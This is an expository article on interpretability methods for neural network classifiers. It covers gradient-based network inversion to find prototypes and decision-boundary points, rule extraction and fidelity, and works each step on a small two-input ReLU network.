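# Extracting prototypes and decision-boundary points from neural networks, and turning them into rules

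## Classifiers, decision boundaries and rule extraction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a medical scan to "tumour" or "no tumour". A neural network learns to do this from labelled examples by adjusting numerical weights, of which a large network has many millions. A person can learn very little from reading the finished weights about which inputs end up in which class. An alternative is to use a search program to find inputs that the trained network assigns to a class with high confidence (prototypes) and inputs where a small change would switch the network's answer from one class to another (boundary points). A second program then fits explicit rules, such as a decision tree or a few inequalities, to these points, in the hope that the rules describe how the network divides up its inputs.

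### From input to decision

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) treats a classifier as a function that turns an input into one score, or logit, for each class. The network chooses the class with the highest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 5 to every score changes no probability or decision, because only the differences between scores matter. With two classes, a single score s is therefore enough, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^-s), the form that *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) uses. The network chooses class 1 when s is above zero, which means that the probability of class 1 is above one half.

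A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, which are intermediate quantities between the input and the output:

h1 = max(0, x1 - 0.5)

h2 = max(0, x2 - 0.5)

s = 8h1 + 8h2 - 2

Each hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes 0.5, then its output rises in a straight line. Such units are called rectified linear units (ReLUs) and are standard in modern networks. For the input (0.6, 0.3), h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0, so the score is -1.2, the probability of class 1 is about 0.23, and the decision is class 0. For the input (0.9, 0.6), the score is 2, the probability of class 1 is about 0.88, and the decision is class 1.

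The gradient of the score s with respect to the input gives the rate at which s changes with each input when the others are held fixed. At (0.6, 0.3) it is (8, 0), so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.08, and a small change in x2 has no effect. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which gives the effect of changing the network while the example stays fixed. At the same input, the slope of s is 0.1 with respect to the weight on h1 and 1 with respect to the constant -2. Both gradients are computed in nearly the same way. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the backpropagation procedure of ordinary training but changed the image and kept the trained weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) summarizes the method as repeatedly adding a small multiple of the gradient to the input with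 the parameters frozen.

A ReLU passes no gradient back when its output is zero. In the example network, the input gradient is therefore zero wherever both inputs are below 0.5, which is a quarter of the input square. Throughout this region the score is -2 and the probability of class 1 is about 0.12, so a search that starts there and follows the input gradient cannot move. Further training could still change the score, because its slope with respect to the constant is 1.

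The score and the probability also have different gradients: the slope of the probability equals p(1 - p) times the slope of the score. As x1 rises past 0.75 with x2 low, the score climbs at a rate of 8 and the probability at a rate of 2. At (1, 1), where p is 0.9975, the score still climbs at 8 but the probability at only about 0.02. Panahi and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised case with two equally common classes that have identical, round Gaussian spreads. The best possible probability function is then steepest exactly on the boundary between the classes, while the corresponding score, under the usual cross-entropy training loss, has the same slope everywhere. Steepness alone is therefore not a safe way to recognise a boundary, and with three or more classes the probabilities can even be *less* steep on the boundary than just beside it.

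### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes. Lee and colleagues define a point as lying on the boundary between two classes if arbitrarily small changes to it can switch the decision from one class to the other. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), which studies large language models, instead defines the boundary as the inputs where at least two classes tie for the highest probability. This excludes points where two classes tie at 0.2 while a third has 0.6, since the network clearly predicts the third class. Panahi and colleagues also exclude such points.

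The two definitions usually pick out the same points, but they can differ where the score is flat. Suppose the constant in the example network were 0 instead of -2. The score would then be zero, a tie, across the whole lower-left square. If the program resolves ties in favour of class 0, the decision changes only along the square's upper and right edges. A search for ties would also return points deep inside the square, where no small change to the input alters the decision.

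With the constant set back to -2, the boundary is where 8h1 + 8h2 = 2, or h1 + h2 = 0.25. Each hidden unit is either at zero or rising, so there are four cases.

| x1 | x2 | Score s | Where s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | -2 | nowhere |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 8x1 - 6 | x1 = 0.75 |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | 8x2 - 6 | x2 = 0.75 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 8x1 + 8x2 - 10 | x1 + x2 = 1.25 |

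The boundary therefore has three straight pieces: a vertical line at x1 = 0.75, a horizontal line at x2 = 0.75, and a diagonal that joins them from (0.75, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75). Class 0 occupies the lower-left square of side 0.75 with its upper-right corner cut off. The network chooses class 1 exactly when x1 > 0.75, or x2 > 0.75, or x1 + x2 > 1.25.

### Prototypes and boundary points

A prototype here is an input found by search to which the network gives at least a stated probability of belonging to a class. It need not be a training example or resemble one. In the example, the choice of this probability threshold matters a good deal. At a threshold of 0.95, the prototypes of class 1 all lie in the upper-right corner, where x1 + x2 is at least about 1.62. Class 0 has none, because its probability never exceeds 0.88. At a threshold of 0.85, every point in the lower-left square, where the probability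 is constant, is an equally good prototype of class 0.

A boundary point is an input found by search that lies on the decision boundary within a stated tolerance. If the tolerance allows probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51, x1 must be within about 0.005 of 0.75 along the vertical piece of the boundary. Only about one random input in eighty would meet that tolerance.

The word "prototype" has two other meanings, both more common than this one. In the first, a prototype is a real example that represents its class well. Bien and Tibshirani, in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012), choose a small set of data points so that most examples are close to a prototype of their own class and few are close to a prototype of another class. On a diabetes dataset they kept 12 prototypes. Classifying new patients by the nearest prototype gave a test error of 24.2%, compared with 28.9%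 when comparing them with all 512 stored patients. The method doesn't use a neural network to choose the prototypes, so they summarise the data and carry no information about what a particular network has learned.

In the other meaning, a prototype is a reference vector that some networks store and use to classify inputs by similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes it as a latent vector, a point in the network's internal representation, which the training procedure extracts from a training image. ProtoPNet, a well-known design, has ten prototypes for each class, according to *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 486 medical-imaging studies that use prototypes in some form. Stored prototypes take part in the network's decisions, unlike inputs found by search, which could be deleted without changing the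 network.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use "prototype" in the sense adopted here. They search for the input that maximises a class's probability, with a penalty that keeps the input from growing too large. Their network for handwritten digits classified every resulting prototype with full certainty, but the images looked realistic only when the search also used a model of what real digits look like, so high confidence does not guarantee that a prototype resembles its class.

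### Rule extraction

Rule extraction aims to produce a description of the network, which points alone do not provide. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik stated the task in the mid-1990s as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs the same way the network does. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on the problem in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and dated the first method to 1988.

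They note that earlier surveys mainly sort the methods by how far each one looks inside the network. Methods that read the weights, called "decompositional" in the older literature, derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them into rules from input to output. The four-case table above is a small example, which gives an exact description by working through what each hidden unit does. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents a method that converts a whole network exactly into a decision tree. Exact descriptions are hard to scale because the number of on-off combinations doubles with each added ReLU. Two ReLUs have four combinations and 48 have about 281 trillion, although inputs may produce only some of them.

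Black-box methods (called "pedagogical" in older papers) use the network's inputs and outputs without reading individual weights. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, submits inputs to the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. It places no requirements on the network's architecture or training, and they note that it could also be applied to classifiers that are not networks. Hailesilassie (2016) points out in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* that black-box methods can be applied to deep networks too, although the black-box algorithms in that review had only been applied to shallow ones.

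*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) is a recent example of rule extraction that shares its name with an older method based on reading a network's weights. When the original data are unavailable, the method draws random inputs within each feature's range, records the network's outputs and evolves a set of if-then rules to match them. The networks in the experiments have 48 hidden units, and the method does not have to enumerate their combinations.

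Gradient search falls somewhat between the two camps. It requires access to the weights to compute a gradient, but it doesn't involve interpreting them one by one or turning hidden units into rules. Hailesilassie classifies HYPINV as a black-box method. HYPINV is built on network inversion, which means finding an input that makes a fixed network produce a chosen output. The classification seems sensible because the rule learner still receives a set of inputs and labels.

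A search program starts from random or real inputs and alters them until the network's output reaches a target, either a high probability for one class or a near-tie between two. It follows gradients if the model supplies them. Otherwise it can use genetic search, which improves a population of inputs by recombination and random change. The network then labels every point found, because a search can fail and leave a point meant for class 1 in class 0. The experimenter discards failed searches, near-duplicates and perhaps inputs unlike anything real, and a rule learner fits a tree or a set of inequalities to the remaining points. Finally, the experimenter draws new inputs that were not used in the search and counts how often the rules and the network agree.

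### Fidelity and accuracy

That last count is fidelity. It is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the rules and the network give the same class. Accuracy is the share on which the rules give the correct class. The terms are easy to mix up and are not always used this way. For example, Kodavanti and colleagues have an "accuracy objective" that counts matches with the network's output, so it measures fidelity.

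Craven and Shavlik measured their extracted trees' fidelity (how often a tree agrees with the network) and accuracy (how often it is correct) on the same test examples. For heart disease, fidelity was 94.1% and accuracy 81.8%, compared with 84.5% accuracy for the network. On a task of recognising promoters, stretches of DNA that start the copying of a gene, accuracy was higher than fidelity. The tree agreed with the network 85.7% of the time and was correct 87.6% of the time, while the network was correct 90.6% of the time. With two classes, exactly one of the pair is right whenever they disagree, so the promoter figures imply that the tree corrected the network on roughly 6% of examples and was wrong on roughly 9% that the network classified correctly. The tree therefore predicts promoters almost as well as the network does, but it misrepresents the network's output in about one case in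 seven.

Fidelity limits how much the accuracy of the rules and the network can differ. If they agree on 94.1% of a test set, their accuracies on that set differ by at most 5.9 percentage points. But high fidelity does not guarantee that a simplified model fits the data as well as other simple models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. Because the task is regression, fit is measured by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. The linear model reached 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs, while a linear model trained directly on the data reached 0.78 against the real costs. This is one network on one dataset, but a single counterexample is enough to show that fidelity provides no such guarantee.

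Fidelity depends partly on how complicated the rules are allowed to be. In *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree three levels deep agreed with a larger model, an ensemble of trees rather than a neural network, at a fidelity of 0.921. Deeper trees can agree more closely, but their rules are longer. Fan, Xiong and colleagues argue in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) that any after-the-fact account must be somewhat inaccurate, because a perfectly accurate one would be the original model. This is a fair warning for networks of practical size, but it is too strong for decisions, since the three inequalities derived earlier reproduce every decision of the example network without reproducing its probabilities.

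Agreement on a finite sample is also weaker than agreement everywhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls surrogates with the first kind of agreement empirical and those with the second faithful. The example shows how much fidelity can depend on the choice of inputs. The simpler rule "class 1 if x1 > 0.75 or x2 > 0.75, otherwise class 0" disagrees with the network only in the small triangle beyond the diagonal, so its fidelity is 96.9% on inputs spread evenly over the whole square. On inputs spread evenly over the small square where both values lie between 0.5 and 0.75, its fidelity is exactly 50%.

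## Gradient search for inputs the network assigns confidently to a class

### The inversion algorithm

Network inversion, which changes a trained network's input while keeping its weights fixed, dates from the 1980s. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, treated prediction, training and inversion as three versions of one problem, each solving for one of the input, the weights and the output given the other two. The University of Stuttgart's *The Algorithm* (1995), a manual page for network-simulation software, describes the procedure in nearly its present form. The version below adds one step, which keeps the input within its allowed range.

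1. Freeze the weights and choose a target output, such as a probability of 1 for class 1.
2. Choose a starting input. The Stuttgart program uses a uniform pattern.
3. Run the network forward and measure the error between its output and the target.
4. Propagate the error backwards through the layers to the input. This gives the slope of the error with respect to each input value.
5. Move the input a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. A fixed step size controls the distance.
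6. Return any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value (projection).
7. Repeat from step 3 until the output is close enough to the target or the steps run out.

Williams tried the method on a network that turned spelling into sound. It took three letters as input, gave one speech sound as output, and had learned seven words, among them "can", "car" and "con". Williams then searched for letters that would produce a given sound, typically taking 50 steps for each sound. With the vowel sound of "car" as the target and the outer letters fixed as c and r, the search filled the gap with an a. With the same target and the letters c and n, it chose an o, as in "con", which the network had learned with that vowel sound. Williams noted that the network was small and the problems simple.

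According to Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (*Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, 1999), Williams introduced the method, and Linden and Kindermann (*Inversion of multilayer nets*, 1989) rediscovered it independently. Linden and Kindermann also minimised a squared error, and proposed inversion as a way to test a network's reliability. They pointed out that the answer is not unique and depends on the starting point. This remains the main difficulty with the method.

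### A search worked by hand

The example network's score is s = 8h1 + 8h2 - 2, where each hidden unit is zero until its input passes 0.5. Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.6) and maximises s with a step size of 0.01. Both hidden units are active, so the gradient is (8, 8) and each step adds 0.08 to each input.

| Step | Input | Score s | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.60) | -0.40 | 0.401 |
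| 1 | (0.68, 0.68) | 0.88 | 0.707 |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.76) | 2.16 | 0.897 |
| 3 | (0.84, 0.84) | 3.44 | 0.969 |
| 4 | (0.92, 0.92) | 4.72 | 0.991 |
| 5 | (1.00, 1.00) | 6.00 | 0.9975 |

The input enters class 1 at the first step and passes a prototype threshold of 0.95 at the third. A sixth step would move it to (1.08, 1.08), but projection would return it to (1, 1), so the search ends there.

A search from (0.3, 0.3) never moves, because it starts in the lower-left square, where the gradient is zero. From (0.6, 0.3), the gradient is nonzero only for the first input. The search moves to (1, 0.3) and stops with a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, which puts the input in class 1 but below the threshold. Only starts with both inputs above 0.5 reach (1, 1). These make up a quarter of the input space, so a single random start fails three times in four. Ten random starts include at least one success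 about 94% of the time.

For class 0, the search descends the gradient. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), it passes through (0.52, 0.52) and stops at (0.44, 0.44), where the gradient vanishes. Starting from (0.95, 0.6), it stops at (0.47, 0.44). Both points lie in the lower-left square, where all inputs are equally good prototypes of class 0, so the point the search returns depends on the start and the step size. The network gives the same output at (0, 0) as at (0.44, 0.44), but someone who saw only (0.44, 0.44) might conclude that class 0 means "both inputs near 0.44".

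### Squared error, probability or raw score

Later searches often replace Williams's squared error with a class's probability or its raw score. In the two-class example, all of these move the input in the same direction, because the probability rises whenever the score does, but the sizes of their gradients differ greatly. The table gives the slope of each objective with respect to s, where p is the probability of class 1 and the target is 1. The example network's score never falls as low as -10, but a larger network's can.

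| Objective | s = -10 | s = -0.4 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the raw score s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximise the probability p | 0.00005 | 0.24 | 0.0025 |
| Minimise the squared error (1 - p)² | 0.00009 | 0.29 | 0.00001 |
| Maximise the logarithm of p | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.0025 |

(For the squared error, the table shows the rate at which the error falls.)

The gradient of the target class's probability p contains the factor p(1 - p), so it is small when p is near 0 or 1. This does little harm near 1, since the search has already succeeded. But if the search starts from an input the network confidently places in another class, p is near 0, and a step size that suits the middle of the range will hardly move the input. Using the logarithm of p, whose negative is the usual cross-entropy training loss, avoids the problem near 0.

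With three or more classes, a class's probability can also rise while its raw score stays the same. Suppose three classes all score 2, so that each has a probability of one third. Lowering the other two scores to -3 raises the first class's probability to 0.987. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the raw score, to get images that show evidence for a class and not merely evidence against the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less clear. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports the same experience but suggests that the softmax function may simply be harder to optimise through, and leaves the cause open. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) applied the search to a classifier of microscope images of tissue. Maximising the raw score gave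 the most recognisable images, after 8,192 steps per image.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so an input can have a high raw score for a class and still get a low probability. A program that searches on the raw score therefore has to check the probability at the end before accepting the input as a prototype.

*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates how well a network has learned each class from the score the search reaches after a fixed number of steps. The reasoning is that a network trained on very few examples of a class will not have learned its characteristics, so the search should fail to find a high-scoring input.

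### Constraints and penalties

If inputs have no upper limit, the raw score may not have one either, so the search needs a range or a penalty. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted λ times the sum of the squared pixel values from the score, with λ chosen by the experimenter. In the example network with λ = 2, the search from (0.6, 0.6) still ends at (1, 1). With λ = 5 it stops at (0.8, 0.8), where the probability is 0.943, just short of the threshold. The search from (0.3, 0.3) now moves, but towards (0, 0) and away from class 1, because only the penalty has a slope at that point. With λ = 5, the score minus the penalty is even higher at (0, 0) than at (0.8, 0.8), -2 against -3.6, so a penalty can make a class 0 input the best result of a search for class 1.

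The result also depends on which inputs the penalty favours. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on images centred on zero, so an input of all zeros represented the average training image. They started their search from that input, and their penalty favoured images close to it.

Lu and colleagues objected to penalties that pull the search towards a chosen reference point, because the penalty conflicts with the target output unless that point already produces it. In their demonstration on a network with six input variables, the search had not converged after 10,000 steps, even with a weak penalty. They proposed making the target output a strict condition and then choosing among the inputs that meet it, for instance the one nearest the reference point or the one with the smallest or largest value of a single variable.

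In the example network, x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 0.5 among inputs with a score of exactly -2. These limits describe the lower-left square perfectly and could go straight into a rule. For a score of exactly 2, both inputs range from 0 to 1, but these limits don't describe the bent line on which the points lie. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also uses more memory and time than plain gradient search.

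Some constraints are more complicated than a range for each input. For these, *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999), a survey of inversion methods, reports that alternating between inverting the network and moving the result back into the set of allowed inputs often works.

Olah and colleagues found that when the only constraint on an image is that each pixel stays in range, the search produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. They traced part of this noise to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. One remedy is a total-variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise but also discourages real edges.

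Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before every step. A pattern that activates the network only at one exact alignment then gains little on average, while a larger shape keeps its effect. *SALVE* (2025) combines these random transformations with a start from random noise and penalties on large pixel values and total variation. It targets features inside the network, but the same procedure works for class scores.

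The search can also adjust something other than pixels. Gustav and colleagues described each image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation) and adjusted those. According to Olah and colleagues, this kind of change alters the path of the search and can make it much easier, but doesn't change which inputs are best. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses magnitude-constrained optimisation, which fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only how the waves line up. This restricts the search to images with a fixed mix of fine and coarse detail.

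### Inputs that are categories

Gradient search requires inputs that can change by small amounts, which a category such as a letter or blood group cannot do. Williams gave each possible letter in each position its own input unit and started the units for unknown letters at the same small value, typically 0.1. The search passes through inputs that correspond to no word, such as one containing a blend of a and o. After the search, Williams chose the letter whose unit had the largest value.

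Rounding to the winning category can change the class the network assigns. Suppose both inputs of the example network were yes-or-no questions, coded 1 and 0, and a search for class 0 stopped at (0.7, 0.4), where the score is -0.4. Rounding gives (1, 0), where the score is 2, which is class 1. The network therefore has to classify the rounded input before a rule learner can use it.

### Finding more than one prototype

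One prototype can misrepresent a class that takes several forms. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of a grocery-store class, whose output unit must respond to both rows of produce and a shopfront. The simplest remedy is to start the search from several different inputs, including dissimilar real images. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, found that methods relying on varied starts or random sampling underestimate the variety of inputs that activate a unit, even in fairly early layers.

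Olah and colleagues instead ran several searches together and added a diversity term that rewards differences between the resulting images. The term compares how strongly pairs of internal features occur together in each image. This corrected at least one mistaken reading. A single search had suggested that one unit detected the tops of dogs' heads, but the varied images suggested fur texture, which real examples broadly confirmed. However, the diversity term can also introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes. For the example network, it would spread the class 0 prototypes over the lower-left square. It would not help with class 1 if the search aimed for the highest possible score, since only (1, 1) has it. To get varied prototypes for that class, the experimenter would have to accept any input that scores above a threshold.

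### The procedure of Tagade and Rumbelow

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) combines several of these techniques for image classifiers. Its search starts from a random image of 224 by 224 pixels and has two stages. The first adjusts the image until the network is about equally likely to assign it to any class. The second minimises the negative of the target class's raw score plus a high-frequency loss, which penalises large differences between adjacent pixels. Random scaling, rotation and shifting discourage patterns that work only in one position. The updates use Adam, an optimiser that adapts each pixel's step size to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 512 steps.

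Balancing removes any initial advantage the random image gives to one class. In the example network, it would move (0.6, 0.6) to (0.625, 0.625), where the score is 0, before the search moves towards (1, 1). It would not help the start at (0.3, 0.3), because the gradient is zero there for this objective too.

Unlike Olah and colleagues, Tagade and Rumbelow change the pixels directly. They report that using waves made the results less representative of the class. Gustav and colleagues obtained recognisable images of distinct tissue types using waves, but with a different kind of network, so the better choice may depend on the model.

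The method, described as "data-independent", does use real images to choose its random transformations. Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 settings on the goldfish class and kept the one whose prototype produced internal activity most similar to that of 100 real goldfish images. That setting allowed scaling between 0.7 and 1.3, rotation of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image. Once the setting is fixed, a search for another class needs no images. The exact choice may not matter much, since the five best settings had similarities between 0.560 and 0.564. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that the procedure also has no defence against networks deliberately altered to give misleading prototypes.

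### Generators that produce many inversions

All the searches so far start afresh for each input, which is slow if a rule learner needs thousands of points. *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) instead trains a generator network to do the inversion. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and its gradients train the generator. After training, each new image takes a single pass through the generator.

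Giving the generator only the intended class produced too little variety, so it instead receives a random list of probabilities, one per class, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The largest entry marks the intended class. Halfway through, the generator also receives a grid of zeros in which one row and one column of ones mark the same class. Its training combines four losses. One compares the requested probabilities with those the classifier gives, another is the cross-entropy for the intended class, and the other two penalise images in the same batch for having similar internal features.

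Suhail and colleagues tested the method on four standard sets of small images, including handwritten digits and photographs of objects. They trained the generator until the classifier gave more than 95% of its images the intended class, but the images looked unlike anything in the training data. An image can match the intended class without high confidence, because a request for class probabilities such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) succeeds with an image whose top class is only slightly more probable than the next. Anyone collecting prototypes this way therefore has to discard images whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

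Several later methods build on this approach. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) reuses the generator to produce inputs that the classifier labels with confidence. *TIE* (2025) performs the inversion during the classifier's training to help it detect unfamiliar inputs. The classifier changes in response to the generated images, so the method shapes a network rather than inspecting a finished one. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) introduces inversion methods that produce random-looking images with near-perfect class scores.

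### Prototypes from image-generation models

Another approach produces realistic images by searching over prompts for a model that already generates them. *When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) and *DEXTER* (2025) both use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image guided by a text prompt. The first uses the classifier's cross-entropy loss to adjust a numerical code that acts as an extra word in the prompt. DEXTER optimises the text prompt itself so that the resulting images activate a target class.

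*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to parts of a classifier. Its prototypes are images that strongly activate one of the classifier's internal feature channels, such as one for a dog's ears, so they are not class prototypes in the sense used so far. The method first uses FLUX.1-schnell, a ready-made image generator, to generate images from the class names. For each channel, it then finds the image with the highest purity and uses that image's class name as the starting prompt. Purity is the channel's activation divided by the combined size of all channels' activations at the same position.

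The method then alternates between adjusting a rotation of the channels, so that each channel responds to a single visual concept, and adjusting the prompts to raise purity. Penalties keep the prompts close to meaningful words and make two images for the same channel differ. The full run takes 15,000 iterations.

ProDG leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, for instance at 73.3% for ResNet-34 on the ImageNet photographs, because it reverses the rotation in the final layer. The unchanged accuracy is therefore no evidence that the images explain the network well. A user study gives more direct evidence. Participants matching explanations to ImageNet images were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that take their prototypes from real images. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each participant saw only three ImageNet cases.

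ProDG needs none of the classifier's training data, which is useful where medical or financial records are confidential. However, Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator may fail to draw concepts absent from its own training data. Specialised fields would need a specialised generator. Olah and colleagues had earlier warned that when a learned model makes the pictures realistic, it can be unclear which details come from the classifier and which from that model.

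Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that text prompts are also a bottleneck, because a prompt may not be able to express what activates the network. Their method guides the diffusion model directly with the activation. It draws many images rather than searching for a single best one, with probability proportional to how common an image is in nature multiplied by e^(βs), where s is the activation and β sets how strongly it affects the probability. With β = 1, if one image's activation is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 7.4. Zhou and colleagues tested this on internal features of the vision model DINOv3. A class score could replace s, but the class probabilities of the resulting images would then need checking, as with any search on the raw score.

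## Gradient search for points on the decision boundary

### The boundary condition

A search for a boundary point must stop where two classes are tied, whereas a search for a prototype can raise one class's score as high as possible. With two classes, the probability of class 1 must be 0.5, so the score s must be 0. With more classes, two scores must be equal and all the others must be lower.

A search for the boundary between two classes must also check that no other class scores higher. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and gives class A the score -4x, class B the score 4x - 4 and class C a constant score of -1. A search that only equalises the scores of A and B returns x = 0.5, where both score -2 but C scores -1 and has a probability of 0.58. A and B don't border each other anywhere, because C's region lies between them, bordering A at x = 0.25 and B at x = 0.75.

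A target probability of 0.5 doesn't work here either. At x = 0.25, A and C each have a probability of 0.47 and B has the rest. A reaches 0.5 only at a smaller x, inside its own region.

Lee and colleagues define the whole boundary of a classifier as the union of the boundaries between all pairs of classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs and a thousand have 499,500, so searching every pair takes far more computation as the number of classes grows. Some pairs, like A and B above, share no boundary, and for them a failed search is the correct result.

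### Inversion to a probability of 0.5

With two classes, the only change the inversion algorithm needs is a target of 0.5 for p, the probability of class 1, so the search minimises (p - 0.5)². In the two-input example network, a search from (0.6, 0.6) with a step size of 0.05 goes as follows.

| Step | Input | Score s | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6000, 0.6000) | -0.400 | 0.401 |
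| 1 | (0.6190, 0.6190) | -0.096 | 0.476 |
| 2 | (0.6238, 0.6238) | -0.020 | 0.495 |
| 3 | (0.6248, 0.6248) | -0.004 | 0.499 |

Each step removes roughly four-fifths of the remaining score, so the search approaches (0.625, 0.625) without landing exactly on it. With a tolerance of 0.49 to 0.51, it can stop after two steps. Near this part of the boundary, a step size above 0.125 makes the search overshoot by more than the error it is correcting.

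The search is much slower from (1, 1), where the probability is 0.9975 and changes very little with the inputs. The first step moves each input by only 0.001, and the search needs about 70 steps to come within the tolerance. A boundary search can start on either side of the boundary, so unlike a prototype search it can stall at both ends of the probability range.

Working with the raw score avoids this problem. The search minimises s² or, with more than two classes, the squared difference between the scores of two classes. The program then checks that no third class scores higher.

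### The linearised step

The raw score also makes it possible to calculate the length of the step. If the score were a straight-line function of the input, the shortest move that brings it to zero would run along the gradient ∇s, and its length would be the size of the score divided by the size of the gradient. This gives the linearised step:

new x = x - s∇s / |∇s|²

Here |∇s|² is the sum of the squared slopes. At (0.6, 0.6) the score is -0.4 and the gradient is (8, 8), so |∇s|² is 128. Each input increases by 0.4 × 8 / 128 = 0.025, and the search reaches (0.625, 0.625), where the score is exactly 0. With many classes, s is the difference between two class scores.

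The gradient may change along the way, so the program repeats the step until the score is close enough to zero. The table shows the results from five starting points.

| Start | After one step | After two steps | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.625, 0.625) | no change | (0.625, 0.625) |
| (1, 1) | (0.625, 0.625) | no change | (0.625, 0.625) |
| (0.95, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.45) | (0.75, 0.45) | (0.75, 0.5) |
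| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.75, 0.45) | no change | (0.675, 0.575) |
| (0.3, 0.3) | undefined | undefined | (0.75, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.75) |

From (1, 1), the search now takes one step instead of about 70. From (0.95, 0.6), the first step moves x2 below 0.5, where one hidden unit switches off and the gradient changes, so the search needs a second step. At (0.3, 0.3), the gradient is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Where the gradient is tiny but nonzero, the step is enormous.

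The same formula works badly if we use the probability instead of the score. At (1, 1), a linearised step towards p = 0.5 would move each input by about 12.6, although the input range is only 1 wide.

The table also shows that a point can lie on the boundary without being the nearest one to the starting point. From (0.55, 0.45), the search travels a distance of 0.2 to (0.75, 0.45), while the boundary point (0.675, 0.575) is 0.177 away. This may not matter for a rule learner that just needs points on the boundary, but it matters a good deal if someone wants to know how small a change would have altered the decision on a particular input.

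### The nearest boundary point

Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1997), in *Location of Operating Points*, give the example of finding the unstable state of a power system that is nearest to its current state. Their method is a constrained search of a trained network's inputs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, pose the same kind of problem for classifiers in general. They call any point on the boundary a flip point, and for an input x they look for the closest one, y:

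minimise the distance between y and x

subject to p(y) = 0.5

With more than two classes, the scores of two chosen classes must be equal at y and all the others must be lower. An image that the network classifies as one of ten digits therefore has nine closest flip points, one for each alternative digit. Further conditions keep every input value within its range and select exactly one option for each categorical input, such as marital status.

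The equality is a strict condition here, as Lu and colleagues recommended. In their demonstration, the penalised search with a target output of 0.5 failed to converge.

The main difficulty is local minima. In the example network, (0.75, 0.45) is a local minimum for the input (0.55, 0.45) because any small move along the boundary increases the distance. A solver that reaches this point will stop there, even though a closer point exists around the corner. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the closest point. In a second paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), they compared solvers from three software packages with one of their own. The solvers almost always reached the same point, and one type of solver found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. This agreement is reassuring, but all of the solvers could still have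 missed a closer point.

If a direct search fails, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary adjust the constants in the network's last layer so that the input x itself lies on the boundary. They then restore the original network in up to ten stages, starting each search from the flip point found in the previous stage. In the example network, changing the constant from -2 to -1.6 puts (0.6, 0.6) on the boundary. At -1.8 the nearest boundary point is (0.6125, 0.6125), and at -2 it is (0.625, 0.625).

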